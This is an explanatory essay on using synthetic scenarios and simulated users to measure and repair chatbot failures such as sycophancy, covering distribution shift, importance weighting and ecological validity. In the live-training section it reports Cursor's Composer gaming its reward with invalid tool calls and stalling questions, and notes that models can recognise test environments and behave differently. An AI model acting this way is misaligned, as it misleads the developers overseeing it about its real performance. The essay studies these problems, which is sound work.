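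Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real people, and used anonymised data from production traffic to help validate its simulators and graders. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, and graded the models on 14 behaviours defined with clinical experts. The same kind of patterns could improve training scenarios, but Transluce tested the models without training them, so its results don't show how much.

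The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But recent models were still willing to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user might be writing about themselves. This was one of seven exploratory behaviours, out of 14 in total, that Transluce identified during the work. A list of failures written in advance could have left them out.

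Transluce also compared consumer apps with the API, the interface that outside programs use to reach a model and most evaluators use to test it. Apart from the banners that direct users to help, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who writes scenarios without reproducing the whole app, but the finding may not hold for failures that depend on an uploaded file or on what the chatbot remembers about a user.

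### One conversation, summarised and rebuilt

The invented exchange about the unanswered messages can show what gets lost if we add the sort of detail a real transcript might contain. The user asks on a Sunday evening for help with an invitation to her mother's seventieth birthday. After a dozen messages, she mentions that her sister hasn't replied about the date, uploads a screenshot of their texts and adds "idk maybe im being dramatic". The model replies that two unanswered messages prove very little.

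The user drops the subject but returns to it on Monday night. "ok but you dont know her," she writes, "she did this at xmas and told me after it was on purpose". She raises it three more times before the model calls the silence manipulative and tells the user to stop making an effort, and the user thanks it and leaves.

A summary might record that the user wanted advice about a relative who was not replying, and that the assistant dropped a balanced view after she objected. After clustering, the failure might be named "abandons sound judgement when users push back without good evidence". From this, a model writes a scenario about a man whose brother has ignored his texts for three days. When the assistant answers sensibly, the man replies, "I disagree. You do not understand my brother. He always does this."

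The scenario loses the user's wording. She hedged, made fun of herself and never said outright that she disagreed. The man in the scenario states his disagreement in complete sentences, which may make the pressure easier for a model to recognise. A developer can ask for typing errors and slang, but the result will be the writing model's imitation of how people type.

The scenario also shortens the exchange to a single objection. In the original conversation, the model held its position at first and gave way only after she had raised the matter repeatedly over two evenings. That conversation also changed subject halfway through. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on claude.ai cover several topics, but its system assigns each conversation to one cluster, so this one might have been filed under party invitations.

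A month earlier, in a separate conversation, the user might have mentioned that her sister was about to start working nights, which would offer an innocent explanation for the silence. Unless the chatbot brought this up in the later conversation, a summary of that conversation could not include it, and a grader reading only the transcript wouldn't know about it. Whether the model had this information would depend on the app's memory feature.

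The screenshot and the settings could change the diagnosis. Perhaps the user's last text to her sister was "fine, do what you want", which doesn't obviously call for a reply. Perhaps she had also set the chatbot to be warm and encouraging. The model might then have misread the screenshot or followed the setting too far, rather than given in to pressure. Each fault would need a different repair, but they all look the same in the scenario.

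When developers write scenarios only about the named failure, they lose information about how often it occurs relative to other cases. Suppose users object in 200 of every 1,000 conversations about family, and have a good reason in 60 of those 200. A model that over-corrected and never changed its answer would be wrong in 30% of the real conversations in which users object. Developers can restore the proportions with a classifier if it can distinguish good objections from bad ones.

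This is difficult because it is often unclear who is right. The sister's admission about Christmas is real evidence, though it doesn't prove she is doing the same thing now. A good reply might concede that the silence could be deliberate and still suggest a phone call. The named failure removes this ambiguity because it describes the objection as lacking good evidence, so the man in the scenario offers none. A grader can then reward the model for standing firm, and the model gets no practice at conceding part of a point.

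The summary can't preserve what happened after the conversation, because the transcript never contained it. The sister may have called on Tuesday, or the two may have sat through the birthday without speaking. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits, since the system has access only to conversations and not to their effects in the world. The user with the spreadsheet came back to report the damage, but people have less reason to tell a chatbot how things turned out with a sister, so a developer would have to ask them.

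### Details worth removing

A summary should leave out some details. If every training scenario involved a sister and a birthday, the model might learn to avoid sycophancy only in conversations about sisters and birthdays.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of distinction for small models with narrow tasks. The system sorts production failures into types, tests the model further to confirm each weakness, and writes new training examples. When the task is to find names in a text, it uses each name at most two or three times and substitutes invented ones, so that the model cannot simply memorise them. But it keeps the examples about as long as the inputs that caused the failures. It also pairs each difficult case with a similar one that has a different correct answer. In all seven tests on synthetic logs, the system improved or preserved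 performance, while simpler retraining reduced it by up to 43 points.

Accidental details are fairly easy to identify in a task like this. They are harder to identify in personal advice, where the sister's night shifts look like background but could change the right answer. A developer with permission to use the full conversation could test each detail by removing or replacing it and having the model respond many times. The scenario doesn't need a birthday if the model gives in just as often without it, but it should include a screenshot if the model gives in 60% of the time with one and 20% without.

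## Distribution shift between synthetic and real conversations

After deciding which details a scenario should keep, developers must decide how many scenarios of each kind to write. A set can be unrepresentative even if every conversation in it is believable. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in a model's training or tests and the mix in real use. When it affects training, developers train the model on the wrong cases, and when it affects tests, they misjudge how much the model has improved.

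### Precision, recall and divergence

Synthetic conversations have low precision relative to real ones if they often contain things users rarely do, such as thanking the assistant after every reply. They have low recall if they leave out things users often do, such as typing half a sentence and expecting the assistant to work out the rest. Low precision mostly wastes training on situations that seldom arise. Low recall is usually worse when the goal is to fix a failure, because the model isn't trained on some of the situations in which it fails.

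Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measure both problems with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

This sum is large when behaviour that is common among real users is rare in the synthetic set, so it indicates low recall. Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q‖P), which indicates low precision. If Q never contains some kind of conversation that P does contain, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, and researchers usually add a small amount to every share to prevent this. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the difficulty by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

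JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical. When they do not overlap, it is about 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

### How the wrong mix exaggerates a fix

Suppose a model gives in to users under three trigger patterns. In pattern A, the user criticises the model's first answer. In pattern B, the user adds a flood of one-sided detail partway through. In pattern C, the user gives a one-sided account in the opening message and never objects to anything. The developers have noticed A and B but not C, so they write half their scenarios about each of the patterns they know. These are invented figures for the model before and after training:

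| Trigger pattern | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Share of synthetic test | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: criticises the first answer | 30% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| B: adds one-sided detail | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C: one-sided from the start | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% |

On the synthetic test, the overall failure rate falls from 30% to 7.5% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10%), a cut of 75%. In real conversations, it falls from 24% to 15.5% (0.1 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%), a cut of 35%. Developers relying on the synthetic test would expect more than twice the improvement that users get, even though every number in the test is correct and the grader made no mistakes.

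In this example, KL(P‖Q) is infinite because Q has no conversations of type C. With natural logarithms, KL(Q‖P) is 1.06 and the JS divergence is 0.29. But these figures don't measure how wrong the developers' estimate is. If training had also reduced failures in those conversations from 20% to 5%, the real improvement would have been 73%, almost the same as in the test, and the divergences would have been unchanged. The error in the estimate depends on whether the model behaves differently in the missing cases than in the tested ones.

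### Importance weighting and its limit

If developers know the real proportions, they can correct a test without rewriting it. In importance weighting, each case counts in proportion to how much more common it is in reality than in the test:

w(c) = P(c) / Q(c)

Suppose the synthetic test had contained patterns A, B and C in the proportions 40/40/20. The weights would be 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 3 for C. The weighted failure rate after training would be 0.4 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.75 × 10% + 0.2 × 3 × 20%, which is 15.5%, the correct figure. Developers can therefore include as many difficult conversations as they like and still estimate the overall rate, if they have a good estimate of how often each kind occurs in real use.

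Reweighting fails when a kind of conversation is missing from the data altogether. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a medical dataset that contains only men. No weighting can make its sex distribution resemble the general population's, because it has no women to weight more heavily.

With the original 50/50/0 mix, the weights are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and the weight for C would require dividing by zero. The weighted failure rate falls from 12% before training to 3.5% after it, a cut of 71%. That is only slightly below the unweighted estimate of 75%, while the true cut is 35%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that if real use includes cases that the training data lacks, the weighted loss is lower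 than the true loss for any classifier, as long as every case carries some loss.

Fang and colleagues propose using weighted training data to represent the real cases it covers, and a small number of real examples to represent the rest. In our example, the weighted scenarios contribute 3.5 percentage points, and a sample of real conversations of type C would supply the other 12, for the correct total of 15.5%. However, developers would have to discover C first. Fang and colleagues point out that existing statistical tests can detect that two distributions differ, but are not good at showing whether one lacks some cases entirely.

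A few examples of a common pattern are better than none, but the estimate then depends heavily on each one. If a test has 490 scenarios each for A and B but only 20 for C, each C scenario would need a weight of 30, and one extra failure among them would raise the estimated overall failure rate by 3 percentage points. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², these 1,000 scenarios give about as much information as 55 drawn at random from real use. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same problem in evaluating classifiers, where a handful of examples can receive very high weights if the two datasets barely overlap.

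Weighting is less clearly useful in training. When Dockès and colleagues predicted whether people smoked from health data with a shifted age distribution, weighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one slightly worse. The flexible model could already fit both young and old people, so the weights only added noise. Language models are extremely flexible, so including every important pattern may matter more than matching its exact frequency. Very lopsided proportions could still cause over-correction.

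Weighting by trigger pattern corrects for how often users criticise an answer, but the calculation still assumes that a synthetic criticism affects the model in the same way as a real one. If the failure rates for A and B fell only half as far with real users as they did in the test, to 17.5% and 20%, the overall rate would fall from 24% to 19.75%, a cut of 18%, even if the developers knew the real proportions perfectly. The developers therefore need to know how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

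### How far simulated users are from real ones

Mehri and colleagues compared real and simulated users on coding and writing tasks, using 5,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset for each task. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and a simulator pursued the same goal in a new conversation. Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background information and reacted to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into embeddings, sorted them into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster.

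They tested 24 simulators. Twenty-two were general language models prompted to act as users, and two were models that other researchers had trained to simulate users. The table gives JS divergences for some of them and, as a baseline, the divergence between two groups of real users.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
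| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| HumanLM (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulator's divergence was about nine times the baseline on coding and 20 times on writing. The best writing result was UserLM's, and it is probably too favorable because UserLM's developers trained it on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test data. Excluding UserLM, the best result on writing was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.466.

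Comparing the text itself would have missed most of this difference in behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues compared embeddings of the raw coding conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a divergence of only 0.042, a tenth of the figure for behaviour. The simulator had the same goal as the real user, so both conversations were about the same program and used many of the same words, which hid the difference in how the two users sought help. A developer who checks synthetic scenarios by comparing their embeddings with those of real conversations could miss similar differences.

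The clusters also show what the simulators got wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users who were terse and issued commands, and it produced too many who were enthusiastic, grateful and careful to say hello and goodbye. It was fairly good at rejecting a proposed solution and asking for an alternative, which is encouraging for anyone simulating pushback. But a user whose code still crashes has an obvious reason to object, and it may be harder to imitate someone who half suspects she is being unfair to her sister.

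Using several simulators does not necessarily help, because many of them behave alike. Nearly a third of simulator pairs had a JS divergence below 0.10. Mixing conversations from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the divergence from real users only to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing. Developers who generate scenarios with three different models may therefore get similar, polite simulated users from all three.

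### Easier users and better test results

Simulated users tend to make an assistant's work easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench to measure this effect. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline and retail customers. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer across the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

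The agent failed 36.4% of the tasks with people but as few as 22.2% with simulators, so a developer relying on the simulator with the lowest failure rate would have missed about two-fifths of the failures. People often began with incomplete information, and some became annoyed when things went wrong. The simulators tended to give the agent everything it needed at the start and to cooperate when it made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

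Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, task results and users' ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users.

Several attempts to correct simulators' unrealistic behaviour with better instructions have had disappointing results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Changing how often a simulator hedges or apologises can evidently disrupt other behaviour, such as when it gives information and when it gives up.

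*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied the problem in conversational search, where users find information by talking to a search system. The simulator's messages initially averaged 37.5 words, while those of real users averaged 12.8. Revising the prompt reduced the simulator's average to 11.0, but a classifier could still distinguish its messages from real ones. The classifier's performance was measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen simulated message a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No prompt brought the AUC below about 0.85. When the prompt included examples of real messages, the AUC was 0.94, even though the simulated messages were then almost exactly the right length.

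Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages reduced the AUC to 0.45. Three human judges each tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 trials per simulator. They succeeded 28 to 30 times with the original simulator but only 4 to 11 times with the fine-tuned one, so each judge mistook the fine-tuned simulator for the human in most trials.

This realism made the test more accurate. When a real user's query found nothing relevant, the original simulator's query still found something relevant 57% of the time, which hid the search system's failure. The fine-tuned simulator's query did so 14% of the time. Tests with a simulator instructed to be brief still substantially overestimated how well the system worked. Real users' queries were shorter, but they also asked for different things.

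However, both studies used stand-ins for ordinary users. Zhou and colleagues paid participants to pretend they had lost a booking or wanted a refund, and people with their own money at stake might be less patient. In the search study, the organisers of a research competition wrote the "real" messages, and the test of realism used only 82 of them. The true gaps could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

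Fine-tuned simulators also seem to work best on conversations similar to their training data. UserLM and HumanLM, two of the better simulators in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, scored 62.0 and 46.9 on the customer-service index, well below ordinary prompted models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simulators' difficulty following the detailed instructions for each role. Simulating people who seek relationship advice would probably require real conversations of that kind, which are among the most private.

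### What an unrealistic simulator does to training

A simulator with obvious faults might still be good enough to train with. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training several copies of the same small assistant, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and changing only the simulator. Each copy held conversations of up to five turns with a simulator, language models scored the conversations for quality, and Group Relative Policy Optimization reinforced the better ones.

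The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. A second version started with a real user's opening message and generated the rest of the user's messages. A third also received a persona, such as an impatient user or one who kept asking about other things. The last was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants at once. Participants compared the two replies at each turn, for at least five turns, and chose the better one. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and scored them in conversations with each simulator.

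| Simulator used in training | People preferring the assistant to the starting model | WildBench win rate against the starting model | Score with the simplest simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing, real first message | not tested | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | not tested | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
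| Fine-tuned on real users | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the simplest role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people had no detectable preference for the trained assistant over the starting model. They chose the trained assistant 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so a small improvement or a small decline is possible. People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting model, and they chose it over the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

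A developer who tested only with the simplest simulator could not have predicted this, since the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 with it. With the fine-tuned simulator, their scores differed by almost 10 points. Changing the simulator between training and testing is therefore a useful check that requires fairly few resources. But it still overstated the improvement in the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, which scored 12 points above the starting model even though people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that this test used the same scoring method as the training, so the assistants may have learned to produce responses that the scoring models rate highly.

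Starting from a real opening message raised the WildBench win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%, about a third of the way to the fine-tuned simulator's 68.4%. A developer who can't fine-tune a simulator on whole conversations may therefore get some of this improvement by using real first messages.

Using a larger model to simulate the user helped only when that model had been fine-tuned on data from real users. With the best role-playing method, the trained assistant beat the starting model 61.3% of the time when the original model played the user, 60.0% when a newer 14-billion-parameter model did and 63.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. Neither change was statistically significant. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more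 like a person, while fine-tuning lets a larger model capture more of how people write.

The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended conversations. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met about 13 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also had an advantage over one trained with a real first message and role-played replies, and this advantage grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on. Both findings are relevant to personal advice, which rarely has one correct answer, but the longest conversations in this experiment had five turns, while Anthropic's relationship conversations averaged 22.

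The results may not apply directly to a repair like Anthropic's. The assistant was far smaller than a leading chatbot, and a more capable one might cope better with users unlike those in its training. All the conversations were in English, and participants in the human study worked only on pieces of writing. Most importantly, the training was meant to improve general helpfulness, not to fix a named failure. Participants chose the reply they liked better, which would be a poor measure of sycophancy.

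A realistic simulator would also produce the failure too rarely to be efficient, since users pushed back in only about a fifth of Anthropic's relationship conversations. A developer would want objections to be much more frequent but still sound like something a real user might write. The developer could generate many conversations with a fine-tuned simulator, select those that contain the trigger pattern, and use importance weights when measuring the overall effect. The simulator would need enough real objections to learn from, and the developer would have to ensure that it did not repeat private details from them.

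A simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant's training proceeds. Suh and colleagues warn that as the assistant changes, it may lead conversations into situations absent from the simulator's training data. The simulator may then respond strangely, and the assistant can learn to exploit its mistakes. They propose starting from part of a real conversation and simulating only a few further turns. This limits the simulator's errors but gives the assistant less chance to learn the value of actions whose benefits may appear only later, such as asking a clarifying question early.

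### Training on live interactions

Developers can train on real users' behaviour instead of simulating it. When Cursor, the programming-tools company, retrains its Composer model, the users in the training data are the same people the model serves, at least until they or their requests change. Training on real use also avoids another problem with artificial environments. The model can sometimes recognise them and behave differently, according to a Cursor researcher in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

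In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version of Composer, convert users' reactions into rewards, and adjust the model's weights. They test the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, the method made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

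These gains are modest and require a great deal of data. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the training signal as noisy and say that they need large batches to see progress. Cursor can collect unusually large batches because, they report, its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions by pressing a key or continuing to type. A failure that affects one conversation in 10,000, and that users don't complain about, would be almost impossible to detect in such data.

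The model can also learn to exploit how a company turns reactions into rewards. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which it had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Customers had been using the versions that learned these behaviors.

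Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is at least harder to get away with in live training, because people trying to get work done will notice. The argument is persuasive for code, which often fails visibly, but much less so for personal advice, since users have less reason to report how it turned out.

Some companies deliberately train models to keep users coming back. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a chatbot already in public use switched to a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, because it produced better engagement in A/B tests. A model could increase engagement by being more useful or entertaining, but it might also do so by flattering users.

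Learning from what users write, instead of from clicks or ratings, does not necessarily solve this problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's next message to judge the reply before it. They give the model the original conversation x together with the user's next message o, and check whether this makes each token yᵢ of the reply y more or less probable:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

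Here π is the probability the model assigns to a token. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive Aᵢ and lowers it for those with a negative one. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the unnecessary words become less probable next time.

The method works well when the user is right. But in the sister example, the model would treat "ok but you dont know her" as a hint about how it should have answered. It might then assign a lower probability to its sensible remark that two unanswered messages prove very little. Training would make it less likely to say so even before anyone objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises how much the user values the reply. That could reinforce sycophancy when developers are trying to remove it.

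Developers can instead take requests from live traffic and get the scores from another source. *CharacterFlywheel* describes using a reward model, a separate model that rates responses, to select live prompts on which the model's responses scored poorly or inconsistently. A developer working on sycophancy could do the same with a grader and written instructions against flattery. This would preserve users' own wording and much of the variety in what they ask. But the developer would again need a simulator to train on anything longer than the next response.

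## Ecological validity: whether the artificial setting stands for the real one

Ecological validity is the degree to which we can infer behaviour in real use from behaviour in an artificial setting. Synthetic scenarios can match production traffic in subject, length and trigger pattern and still put the model in an unusual setting. For example, a real user may have months of history with the chatbot, while a synthetic one usually has none. Synthetic scenarios can also look like exams, which real conversations rarely do.

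### Brunswik's two ideas

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in a much narrower sense, for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing it indicates in a person's surroundings. For example, distant objects usually cast smaller images on the retina, so image size is a cue to distance, though an unreliable one because objects also differ in size. His definition does not concern whether an experiment is realistic.

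Brunswik had a separate term, representative design, for making experiments generalise. Researchers specify the conditions they want to draw conclusions about, then sample situations from those conditions as they would sample people from a population. To study how well people judge distances in cities, they might pick scenes at random from city streets.

*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later psychologists conflated the two ideas. Ecological validity came to mean, loosely, that an experiment resembles everyday life, and critics often use the term to dismiss experiments without defining it. The dispute is older than the term. In the late 19th century, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed their escapes. The researcher Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not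 be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what specifically was wrong with them.

Holleman and colleagues think Thorndike had a point, and recommend that researchers name the specific context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". A developer could specify, for example, adults who ask for relationship advice in the consumer app, with its memory feature on, in conversations of about 20 turns. Other people on the team could then check the synthetic scenarios against that description, which they couldn't do if the only stated goal were realism.

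We can also apply Brunswik's original idea by treating a model's score on synthetic scenarios as a cue to its failure rate in production traffic, and measuring how strongly the two correlate across models.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined an experiment as ecologically valid to the extent that its subjects experience the environment as having the properties the investigator thinks it has. A laboratory is therefore suitable for studying how young children react to a strange situation, because it is strange to them, but less suitable for studying how they behave at home, because it tends to make them more anxious. By this definition, a scenario copied accurately from real use could still be invalid if the model treated it as a test.

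### Related kinds of validity

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and situations. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats ecological validity as the special case in which those situations occur naturally. If a fix for sycophancy works on synthetic scenarios in both English and Spanish, that is some evidence of external validity, but it doesn't show that the fix works for real users in either language.

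Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A grader that counts all agreement as sycophancy has poor construct validity, even when run on real conversations.

*Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, gives a common definition of ecological validity as the "functional and predictive relationship" between patients' test performance and their behaviour in real-world settings. Researchers often evaluate this in two ways. Verisimilitude is how closely the demands of a test resemble those of everyday life, which is a matter of judgement. Veridicality is how well scores predict everyday behaviour, which requires data. Ecological validity also differs from surface realism, because a test of memorising word lists has little verisimilitude but might still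 predict who will forget to take their medicine.

### Five departures from real use

De Vries and colleagues identify five common ways language research departs from real use. They wrote about systems such as voice assistants and database search, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, but each departure has a counterpart in synthetic scenarios.

The first is synthetic language. Researchers at the time often generated sentences from hand-written grammars, which produced questions that were hard even to read. Language models have largely solved that problem, but simulated users now tend to be too fluent and polite.

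The second is artificial tasks, such as a game in which players find a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. A quarrel with a sister is a natural subject for a conversation with a chatbot, but the task can still be artificial in another way if the scenario exists only to see whether the model will give in. Real users often want several things at once, such as an invitation to a birthday party and some reassurance.

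The third is collecting data from people who would never use the system. The needs of blind people partly inspired a well-known dataset of questions about images, but sighted workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot". When other researchers collected questions from blind people, 21% required reading text in the picture. Many of the photographs were too poor for the question to be answered, and existing models struggled. Synthetic scenarios are even further from real use, because the model writing the user's messages has no problem to solve.

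The fourth is scripting. In one dataset, workers playing customers were told they wanted a Chinese restaurant in the south of a city. One wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." A real customer would more likely type "Chinese restaurant". Something similar can happen when developers give a language model a named failure and a trigger pattern. In the rebuilt conversation about the sister, "ok but you dont know her" became "I disagree" in this way.

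The last is limiting the exchange to a single turn. De Vries and colleagues cite a small study in which 36% of the questions people asked a database depended on earlier parts of the conversation. They also criticise tests that supply a correct conversation up to the last turn and score only the next response. In real use, a system has to deal with the user's reaction to its mistakes, and these tests don't measure how well it recovers.

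Using only natural training data would be very expensive. De Vries and colleagues suggest starting with small, ecologically valid test sets and continuing to train on less natural data where necessary. Anthropic broadly followed this pattern when it repaired its model's relationship advice, training on synthetic scenarios and testing on real conversations.

### When realism and prediction come apart

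An artificial-looking scenario can be ecologically valid. Suppose a developer writes 200 blunt prompts, such as "My sister hasn't texted back. She's punishing me, right?", that clearly don't resemble a sample of real conversations. Three models give sycophantic answers to 10%, 20% and 40% of the prompts, and the same models are sycophantic in 4%, 8% and 16% of real conversations about family. The scores are much higher than the real rates, but they rank the models correctly, and multiplying each score by 0.4 gives the real rate.

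With only three models, this could be a coincidence. The relationship might also stop holding once the developer trained a model on similar prompts, since the model could improve on blunt questions without improving on subtle ones. The developer would need to keep checking the prompts against real conversations, but wouldn't necessarily need to make them more lifelike.

A scenario can also be convincing but predict poorly. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, used GPT-4o to create 44 virtual patients for training clinicians in communication. When participants tried to tell the virtual patients' responses from those of real patients, their accuracy on the virtual ones was below chance. This result doesn't show whether a clinician who communicates well with virtual patients will do so with real ones.

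Simulated patients can also be more certain than the people they stand for. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to read hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about them. Four language models then answered the same questions while playing people of various ages, backgrounds and levels of education. The models chose "I don't know" less often than people did. On factual questions, all four models' answers were also closer to those of people with college degrees than to those of people without them.

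A hospital that tested its summaries only on simulated patients would therefore probably overestimate how many readers understood them, especially among those most likely to need help. However, the human participants were also only imagining they were patients.

Simulated users can be too generous as well as too certain. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale's length for overall performance and 55% for how human it seemed. A developer using such ratings could easily mistake a mediocre agent for a good one.

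### Medical triage in four formats

How a test presents a case and collects the answer can change the result considerably. A widely reported study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers gave the chatbot written cases in an exam-like format and required it to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), using only the information in the message and asking no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of this error came from the format.

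In their first study, the researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages without restrictions. The difference between formats was largest for a case of severe asthma. When asked to pick a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

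Their second study used 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's message without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models answered the cases in four formats, with these levels of accuracy:

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
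| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time, the most natural combination, a patient's message with a free-text answer, had the lowest accuracy. The form of the answer had almost no effect on accuracy with the original wording, but changed it by nearly six points with patients' messages. A developer who changed only the wording or only the form of the answer could have drawn different conclusions from the same 60 cases.

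Only four of the cases were unambiguous emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency of these in 17% of responses in the original exam format and in 50% of free-text replies to patients' messages. However, in all of the free-text underestimates, the models recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which counted as C (within 24 to 48 hours) instead of D. In 60% of free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after one response.

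The study involved no real patients, so we can't tell from it which format is closest to the truth. We also can't fully separate changes in the models' advice from changes in how that advice was scored. The study did not reproduce the original 51.6%. That figure came from 16 variations of each of the four emergencies, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues used one version of each. ChatGPT Health had originally underestimated one of those four versions.

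Still, the asthma case matters to anyone repairing a particular failure, because one case can go from always wrong to always right between two formats even if average accuracy is similar. A developer who trained against the asthma error as it appeared in the exam format could be correcting a mistake that some models never made when answering in their own words.

### Sycophancy after two weeks of real use

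Synthetic scenarios about personal advice usually begin with no conversation history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether this affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each.

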